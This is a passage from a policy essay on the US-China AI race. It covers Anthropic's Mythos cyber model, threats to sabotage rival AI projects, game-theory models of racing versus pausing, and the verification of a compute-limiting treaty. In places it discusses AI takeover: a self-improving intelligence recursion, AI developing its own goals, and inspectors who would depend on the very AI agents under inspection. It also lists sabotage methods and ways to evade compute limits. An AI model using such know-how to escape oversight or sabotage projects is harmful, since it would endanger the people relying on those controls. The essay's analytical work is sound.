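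American companies got the first chance to fix their software. Anthropic's selected partners, a group called Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Chinese companies had no access. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China complained that Chinese companies would have to find and fix the same flaws by themselves, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. China's banks, energy companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software, so they could remain exposed for longer.

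Part of this advantage spreads to rivals. When the developers of an open-source program publish a repair, a Chinese bank can install it as easily as an American one. The American bank still benefits from getting the repair earlier, and from repairs to private software that its rivals don't use.

The US government may have gained an offensive advantage too. Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic placed about six engineers at the National Security Agency, the main American electronic spying agency, to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Successful operations would be secret, so the government could easily have gained more than the public record shows.

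The lead over China lasted at least a few months. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models at exploiting flaws in Chrome. The lead over other American companies was probably shorter. The Council on Foreign Relations cited a report in April that OpenAI was about six months behind. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reported that a Chinese security company claimed to be finding flaws on a scale approaching that of Mythos. A specialised system might be enough for a country to catch up in finding flaws, even without the best general model.

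People in China took the model seriously. One security analyst quoted by Anthropic compared China to people sharpening swords while their opponent "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". By August, Chinese officials feared the United States could use such models as weapons and were considering a list of countermeasures, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xis visit*. They also asked why Anthropic had denied China access for ordinary purposes.

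Fear did not make Beijing noticeably more compliant. When the US treasury secretary suggested sanctions on developers that stole American AI, China's commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures", The Next Web reported. China did want a friendly atmosphere for Xi's visit to the United States in September, but that could have had more to do with trade than with Mythos.

Mythos therefore gave American companies better defences, probably gave American spies better tools, and made Beijing anxious. There is no public evidence that it let Washington dictate anything. A future model might do more, but this kind of lead is hard to save for a crisis. The United States would have to use the model before China copied it or repaired the flaws it exploited, and using it would reveal some of those flaws to China.

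### The threat to sabotage a runaway project

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would sabotage a country's AI project before it could give that country a decisive advantage. A sensible government would expect this, they argue, and so wouldn't try to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

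A rival could choose from several levels of attack:

1. It could spy on the project by hacking its staff's phones and messages.
2. It could secretly spoil a training run, for instance by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often.
3. It could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with software.
4. It could bomb or fire missiles at the data centre.
5. It could threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI.

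Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks would be fairly easy. Large data centres are visible from space, and nobody can currently defend them from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. It also wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal employees.

They expect rivals to worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over AI research completely. In their example, a company makes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the company would get through a decade of AI development in a year. A recursion could threaten rivals whether or not its owner kept control of it.

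Sabotage can be useful without destroying a project. The American lead is only months long, so ruining a training run that took several months could remove much of it. But several American companies are near the frontier, with data centres in many places. China would have to slow down all of them, since spoiling one company's model might just put another American company in front.

### Why sabotage might fail

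Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone would recognise a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress has no equally obvious point at which a rival should act. Goldstein reports that AI wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026. A Chinese intelligence officer would struggle to tell when such a company had handed its research over to AI completely.

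Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that an attack would do enough. The victim could rebuild, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. If China wasn't confident of success, its threat would be less believable.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that threats don't need precise limits. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to act. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take days or weeks. If he is right, a rival would have to attack before it knew whether the recursion was working.

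The threat of sabotage might not deter a country even if the sabotage would succeed. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues argue that a country would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its rivals could raise the pressure in stages. This shows that threats could slow a determined country, but not that they would stop it.

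Threats of sabotage also work only if AI projects are secure enough to keep out criminals but weak enough for rival governments to watch and damage them, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Better protection could upset this balance. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, which would be much more dangerous.

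### Whether one nuclear power would attack another

Missiles fired at a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman cite this danger as a reason not to race, but it is also a reason to expect restraint, because China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer even a cyberattack with nuclear weapons if the attack did enough damage.

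The historical precedents for attacking an American or Chinese AI project are weaker than they first appear, because both countries already have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it.

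Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter in the Perry World House collection, adds that China may not want to attack. It could let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and try to use them better. A secret attack would be hard to deter because the victim might not know whom to punish. But an attack small enough to hide would probably do less damage.

Theft and covert sabotage therefore seem much more likely than missile strikes. They may be almost as damaging to a country's lead, and the country can hardly start a nuclear war over a stolen model.

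### What a leading country can do

A government that hopes to dominate nuclear rivals needs a very fast jump in capability, industry that can keep up with it, a way to defeat retaliation, and enough time to use all this before anyone interferes. A lead of several months in model quality provides only part of the needed jump in capability. It could still bring better intelligence, stronger conventional forces and earlier warning of software flaws.

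Mueller points out that a country protecting its lead can't make its AI projects as safe as possible from attack and also leave them vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. He prefers measures that help with one problem without worsening the other, such as learning to identify who carried out a cyberattack, or having spare facilities so that one attack can't stop everything.

Some researchers think winning should not be the main aim. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on avoiding disaster however AI develops, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's new weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

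A country that is behind can also start preparing long before its own models catch up. Decoys, better-hidden submarines and prompt software repairs would all make a leader's new weapons less useful.

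## Whether rivals would stop if others did

A government can refuse to slow down because it expects its rival to keep going, even if it doubts that a lead would let it dominate anyone. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he often hears that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Many of the people who tell him this also say they are not China experts.

If the United States stopped, China's response would depend on how much each government wants to win and how much it fears a disaster. Researchers have tried to work out that response using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

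### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. People who think an AI race is inevitable usually have something like this in mind.

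*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only under certain conditions. In its model, two equal countries each choose between developing AGI carefully and rushing. The first to build it gets a large prize and the second a smaller one. If either country rushes, both suffer a loss, which represents dangers such as war or losing control of AI.

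Suppose, with invented numbers, that being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that rushes while its rival is careful has a 75% chance. In the first table, the shared cost is 10, and each pair lists the American payoff first.

| Shared cost of 10 | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
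| **US rushes** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. By rushing, the United States gets 70 instead of 60 if China holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if China rushes too. The same is true for China, so both rush and get 50, when they could have had 60 if both had held back.

The second table raises the shared cost to 30 and changes nothing else.

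| Shared cost of 30 | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **US rushes** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

If China is careful, the United States now does better by being careful too. If China rushes, the United States still does better by rushing, because it will suffer the shared harm anyway. This is a trust dilemma. When both countries are careful, or both rush, neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call these two stable outcomes Nash equilibria.

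The change happens when the shared cost passes 20, which is what a country expects to gain by rushing against a careful rival. Rushing raises its chance of being first by 25 percentage points, and being first is worth 80 more than being second. In general, if *A* and *B* are the values of being first and second, *x* is a careful country's chance of beating one that rushes, and *c* is the shared cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c* and a trust dilemma when it is smaller. If Chinese laboratories can match an American breakthrough within months, *A* and *B* are close, and a fairly small shared cost is enough to make both countries prefer restraint.

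The trust dilemma is also called the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong think AI competition is similar, with trade and the avoidance of dangerous misunderstandings among the benefits of cooperation. They don't estimate how much a country could gain by abandoning cooperation, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the second table is more accurate than the first.

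Diplomacy is much harder in a prisoner's dilemma than in a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each country keeps a treaty if it is confident enough that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by breaking the treaty even when it is certain its rival will keep it, so the treaty needs penalties large enough to outweigh that gain. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic penalty could do this when a state thinks its survival is at stake.

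In the second table, the United States should be careful if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that China will be careful too. If the shared loss were 60, a one-in-three chance would be enough. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the more dangerous a race is, the less sure each country has to be that the others will be careful, so methods of checking compliance can be imperfect.

A promise alone provides little of this confidence, because a country that had already decided to rush would make the same promises as a sincere one. It would get 50 instead of 30 if it persuaded its rival to be careful.

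### Trading safety for speed

Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a level of 0.5 has a 50% chance of causing one.

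A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when teams' capabilities range from 0 to 1. With that range, a team that abandons all precautions gains as much speed as it would from the largest possible advantage in capability.

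| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |

More hostility and more teams both increase the danger, and, more surprisingly, so does knowing how rivals are doing. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader chooses the highest safety level at which the second team still won't try to overtake it. That level is the lead divided by the level of hostility, *e*. With full hostility, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.6 lowers the chance to 40%. This supports Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead leaves room for caution. Halving hostility would reduce the danger as much as doubling the lead.

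The result about information suggests that the tests governments now publish to estimate how far behind China is could make a close race more dangerous, by showing both countries how close it is. But secrecy also makes agreements harder to reach, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, and partial secrecy can be worse than none. If two teams with *e* = 0.5 each know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 56%, which is higher than when both know everything.

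In this model, a disaster is never worse than a bitter enemy's victory, so the model cannot represent a government that would rather lose than risk human extinction.

### Adding the choice to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow disaster to be much worse than defeat. Two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or to pause until they can build it with maximum safety. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster. The states' choices depend on four variables:

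- **The capability gap** is how far the leader is ahead of the follower in computing power, research and wealth.
- **The winner's advantage, *W*,** is how much better it is to win than to lose safely. It ranges from 0, if the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of lost control, *C*,** is how bad a disaster would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
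- **Uncertainty** is how hard it is to predict the winner from the capability gap.

The model has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both states fear disaster so much that they pause. In "Preemption", both race because they fear losing the race more than they fear disaster. In "Trust", the trust dilemma, both pause or both race depending on what each expects the other to do. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

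The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often about 5%, but at least 38% of them put the chance of some catastrophic outcome at 10% or more.

### Two equal states

In a simplified case, the two states are equally capable, and a state that races alone always wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth −*C* to both. The table gives one state's payoffs.

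| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state pauses** | 1 − *W*/2 | 0.85(1 − *W*) − 0.15*C* |
| **This state races** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.85(1 − *W*/2) − 0.15*C* |

If both pause, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of eventually winning, so each expects a payoff of 1 − *W*/2, the average of 1 for winning and 1 − *W* for losing. If one breaks the agreement and races, it has an 85% chance of winning safely and a 15% chance of causing a disaster, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*. A mutual pause is therefore stable when 1 − *W*/2 is at least 0.85 − 0.15*C*.

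When *W* is 1, the left side is 0.5, so *C* has to be at least 2.33. This means the government has to think that disaster would be worse than defeat by more than twice as much as victory would be better than defeat. When *W* is 0.5, the left side is 0.75 and *C* only has to be 0.67. An agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence would make a pause easier to keep by lowering *W*.

The result also depends heavily on the 15%. For any risk *r*, *C* has to be at least *W*/(2*r*) − 1.

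| Risk of disaster if a racer wins | *C* needed when *W* = 1 | *C* needed when *W* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 4 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0 |

Mutual racing is also stable, however large *C* is. A state whose rival is already racing gets 0.425*W* more by racing than by pausing, because the risk of disaster is 15% either way and only racing gives it a chance of winning. Fear of disaster lets the two states keep an agreement, but only if each trusts the other to keep it.

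In the full model, a state that races alone can still lose, so a state can prevent some disasters by pausing even when its rival races. When *W* is 1 and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels Roussel and colleagues consider, racing alone raises a state's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 82%. Under their formulas, a mutual pause is then stable if *C* is at least about 1.6. If *C* is above about 8.9, each state would pause whatever the other did. Between those values, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause.

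At the higher level of uncertainty, a mutual pause becomes stable at a *C* of about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but in their formulas one state always wins. The uncertainty works more like luck in determining which state wins, and it encourages restraint because cutting corners improves a state's chances less.

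### A leader that pauses and a follower that races

Now suppose one state is far enough ahead to have a 90% chance of winning if both pause. The follower has only a 10% chance, but it can raise this to 33% by racing while the leader pauses. With *W* at 1 and low uncertainty, the formulas give three ranges:

- If *C* is below about 1, both race.
- If *C* is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the follower races.
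- If *C* is above about 3.7, both pause.

American critics of a unilateral slowdown fear the middle range. In this example the leader is still right to pause, because it wins two times in three anyway and avoids causing a disaster itself.

A large lead lets the leader pause without relying on the follower. But the follower has to fear disaster much more before it will pause (*C* has to reach 3.7 instead of 1.6), because it has little to lose by gambling when it expects to be defeated anyway. If the leader could convincingly promise to share enough of the benefits to reduce *W* to 0.5, the follower would pause when *C* was above about 1.3.

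### Whether a pause is temporary or permanent

Roussel and colleagues assume that after a pause, somebody eventually builds superintelligence safely and wins. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that if both countries pause, nobody builds it. Under that assumption, a country whose rival has paused should pause too if the chance of disaster is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how much better winning would be than nobody building superintelligence, and *D* is how bad a disaster would be.

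A 10% chance of disaster is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma if disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and a 1% chance is enough if it would be 99 times as bad. The post was a reply to a writer who thought the chance would have to be well above 50%, which is true only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

This formula does not include the loser's fate, because nobody loses if nobody builds superintelligence. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the loser's fate matters a great deal. Fear of defeat is therefore a better reason to break a temporary pause than a permanent one.

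The difference is clearest for governments that, as Katzke and Futerman assume, care above all about survival and consider being at an enemy's mercy as bad as extinction. If everyone is certain to survive under a permanent ban, such a government gains nothing by winning, so even a small risk of disaster should stop it from racing. But if the pause will end with one country dominating the other, *W* is 1 and *C* is 0. Keeping to the pause then gives each country a 50% chance of surviving as an independent power, while racing alone gives it 85%, so the same government would break the pause even though it would keep a permanent ban.

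A permanent ban has its own difficulties, since governments would have to forgo the benefits of superintelligence and maintain the agreement indefinitely. Most proposed slowdowns, including Amodei's, are temporary, and their supporters need to explain what will happen to the loser of the race once the slowdown ends.

### Choosing again and again as AGI approaches

Real countries can change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated game. When players meet repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last, they can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other for cheating. If they know which round will be the last, cooperation fails because nobody can punish cheating in that round. Both players therefore cheat in it, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

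AGI complicates this, because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues assume it has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. Until it does, countries earn returns from ordinary AI, and these can reward restraint. In the first table above, a country with a careful rival gains 10 points by rushing. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, earning just over 1 point more per round from careful development is enough to offset that gain. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn 10 points more per round.

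Restraint is easier to maintain when AGI seems far away. Countries that wait until it is close before negotiating will find it harder to trust each other. Restraint may also cost money in the meantime. If companies earn more from ordinary AI by releasing new models quickly, they have another reason to rush.

A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of AI to more countries. Root finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation to stop the spread.

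### Several players, companies and different beliefs

All of these models leave out things that could change their conclusions, and most have only two players. If five equal states paused in the simplified case, each would have only a 20% chance of eventually winning. With *W* at 1, the pause would be stable only if *C* were at least 4.33, compared with 2.33 for two states. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious player decides what happens to everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these have enough compute to compete at the frontier, so a two-player model is reasonable for now, but it will become less so if cheaper methods let more countries take part.

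Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their companies, but in the United States the companies mostly choose how fast to go. A company may also have more to lose from coming second than its country does. In the earlier example, a country gains 20 by rushing against a careful rival. A company would gain 25 by rushing if second place were worth nothing to it. With a shared cost of 22, the countries would be in a trust dilemma while their companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. The governments could agree to slow down, but each would have to force its companies to comply.

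Individual leaders may have personal reasons to race. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might think building it quickly will decide whether they die or live almost forever. The post's author thought this might influence the heads of AI companies but probably not government officials. Officials have electoral motives instead, and Roussel and colleagues note that an American president's need to win the next election can conflict with the country's long-term interests.

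In most of the models, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a loser's AI could cause one too, coming first would offer less protection. The LessWrong post suggests that in that case, if the danger is high enough, each country would pause regardless of what the other did. The models also usually assume that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one. If a close race makes both countries more careless, the models underestimate how dangerous racing is.

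The most important assumption for diplomacy is that both countries agree about the danger. Suppose the United States puts the shared harm at 30 and China puts it at 10. China will rush whatever the United States does. The United States knows this and rushes too, although both would prefer that neither rushed. Persuading only one government that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough to stop either from rushing.

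### What American leaders believe

The heads of the leading American AI companies say the danger is real. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman has said it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not.

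In the simplified case, a 10% risk makes a mutual pause stable if *C* is at least 4. Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than defeat by China should therefore welcome a pause that China also kept. This is consistent with Amodei's support for a verifiable freeze that included China.

The American government's position is less clear. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". He had told the United Nations two months earlier that the United States would win superintelligence, so these remarks are weak evidence of a settled view.

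Roussel and colleagues argue that rising concern is making a pause more likely. They point to opinion polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments created in 2023 and 2024. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly. But much of the official action came before the Trump administration began describing AI as a race. The polls also mostly measure how likely people think a disaster is (*r* in the simplified case), while Roussel and colleagues' argument is about how bad it would be (*C*). A higher *r* would also make a pause more likely, but only if the people in power shared the public's view.

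*Superintelligence Strategy*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warns that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return, and that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. For an official who really held that view, *C* would be below zero.

### What Chinese leaders believe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be safe. The American Enterprise Institute replied with the familiar warning against stopping alone and noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence.

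Wu's plan describes one company's goal, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Chinese government shares it. They note that Chinese AI development lacks the extreme secrecy that surrounded the development of nuclear weapons. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Technology companies do much of the lobbying and benefit if Washington believes the story, though that doesn't make it false.

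Chinese companies have become more ambitious. Thompson writes that several experts used to insist China wasn't "AGI-pilled", meaning its government and laboratories did not take AGI seriously. In November, jacquesthibs thought Chinese companies were beginning to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". A company that builds self-improving AI could start an intelligence explosion without believing one was possible.

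The Chinese government worries about losing control of AI, but it seems to worry more about people using AI to cause unrest. In September, after a week of American warnings that AI could destroy humanity, Beijing dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering". The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes China's more immediate fear as AI helping people to tear society apart. But the newspaper's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that the American researchers described.

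On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language about such a danger in a Chinese publication of that authority. But the article did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

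Beijing also sees American calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). This could mean that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, with China fearing disaster but doubting that the United States would keep its word. It could also mean that Chinese leaders think the danger is small and would race whatever the United States did. It is hard to tell which from articles and speeches, because a government in either position would benefit if its rival slowed down. If Beijing made a leading Chinese laboratory delay a model for safety reasons, that would be much stronger evidence that it fears disaster, because China would be giving something up.

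## Whether an agreement could be checked and enforced

Even if two governments both want to slow AI down, each needs evidence that the other is doing so. That evidence can be imperfect. In the earlier trust dilemma, a two-in-three chance that China would be careful was enough for the United States. Verification, the methods countries use to check each other's compliance, has to raise confidence to about that level. The difficulty of doing this depends on what the agreement limits.

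### What an inspector would have to see

| What the agreement limits | What an inspector has to find out |
|---|---|
| Size of training runs | How many calculations went into each model |
| Computing clusters | Where the AI chips are, how many there are and how they connect |
| Automated AI research | What AI agents inside the laboratories are working on, and how much compute they use |
| Deployment | Which models companies are running, for whom and with what safeguards |

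Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations chips perform. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the most FLOP they could have done. An inspector who knows where a country's chips are can therefore calculate the most computation it could have used for training without seeing any of its models, which is why most proposals begin with chips.

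Automated research is much harder to detect. From outside, AI agents designing a better AI look like AI agents answering customers' questions, so an inspector would have to read the laboratory's own records. When four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025, they thought existing models were not yet good enough at research for this to matter much, but that is no longer safe to assume.

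Limits on deployment are fairly easy to check when customers use a model over the internet, but nobody can check how people use an open-weight model on their own machines.

Laboratories can also get around a limit on training size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several ways, such as distillation, improving an old model with a run just below the limit, or giving a finished model more computing time for each answer.

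### Finding the chips

Chips are easiest to track when they are new. Very few factories can make them, so a register could record each chip as it leaves the factory and which data centre it goes to. Chipmakers already have sales records, and Ansari thinks governments could build a register fairly soon. It would miss chips from a secret factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think nobody will be able to hide a sufficiently advanced factory in the next few years.

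Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has found the buildings for only 15% of them. Epoch AI used public information and looked only for large sites, so governments should do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for. The MIRI researchers estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

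Satellites can already find large data centres, mostly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s needs the same kind of cooling unit as a hotel or hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones.

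Electricity records help identify data centres, which, unlike most offices, use nearly the same amount of power day and night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use steady power, and a foreign inspector would need the electricity company's cooperation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often this method produces false alarms.

The next table shows why small sites matter. It gives the time a cluster would need to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The times come from the MIRI draft. The last column combines judgements from that draft and from Koopmanschap and Barten, and assumes that the owner makes no special effort to hide the site.

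| Size of cluster | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | How easily other governments could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | Hard to miss |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | Satellites can usually find it |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 H100s | 4 months | Very hard from outside |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Hard even for the host government |

A site that a government deliberately hid could be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. In a year, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 100 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Satellites and electricity records could therefore reassure a government that its rival had no gigantic secret project, but a smaller project that was still dangerous might escape notice.

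### Watching what known chips do

Nvidia's H100 chip already counts the operations it performs, but the company designed the counters for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. By that estimate, if work began now, the chips would be in wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would still lack the meter, and a total count of operations would not by itself show what the calculations were for.

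A location check is closer to ready. A server sends a coded challenge to a chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. This could expose smuggling, but it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

Each country might also distrust a meter that the other designed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters and leaves a cluster, which would avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from the record whether the calculations broke the rules.

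On-site inspection needs no new technology, but it only works at sites inspectors know about. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and rerun part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. They could also require slow connections between chips, so that a data centre could serve customers but not train large models. In 2025, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model did. This restriction may not work for long, since start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

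Resident inspectors would learn the most. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read messages, code and experiment logs, question staff and investigate the jobs that used the most compute. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators is similar, but the inspectors in this proposal would work for a rival government. The inspectors could detect automated research, which satellites and chip meters can't, and enforce limits on how long agents work unsupervised.

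Companies already keep most of the necessary records, but inspectors would have far too much to read. AI Frontiers suggests that AI agents, possibly the company's own, could search the records for inspectors. An inspector who relied on the company's agents would be trusting the systems under inspection.

Whistleblowers can reveal a secret project that outsiders have missed. The MIRI draft would void any contract that stops them from speaking, and would offer them and their families asylum. The European Union already protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. Informing on a government's secret project is much more dangerous, particularly in China, so Washington might learn less about Chinese cheating than Beijing would about American cheating. Whistleblowing will also become less effective if AI agents replace engineers, because fewer people will know about each project.

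### The 2025 draft agreement

The MIRI researchers combined nearly all these methods to support a halt that might last for decades. Their proposal would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or retraining an existing one with more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission and could use only approved methods. Owners would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) to a registered site. The limit is this low because 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

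Companies could keep running their existing models, and the treaty could exempt work in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. Governments would restrict research into better general training methods, training across scattered sites and more efficient AI chips.

The United States and China would form an executive council, and either could veto its decisions. A technical body would coordinate inspections, keep the register and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change the limits immediately for 30 days. Each monitored training run would need written approval from inspectors representing both countries.

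A country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, and the host would have to allow it within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each visit unanimously. This is a serious gap, because China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The treaty would need a rule that stopped a suspected country from voting on its own case.

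The researchers outline one hypothetical path to the treaty, in six stages:

1. Leaders make a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on vital systems such as power grids and hospitals.
2. They set up secure communication channels, warn each other about large training runs and exchange confidential lists of important AI systems and data centres.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
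4. The full treaty takes effect.
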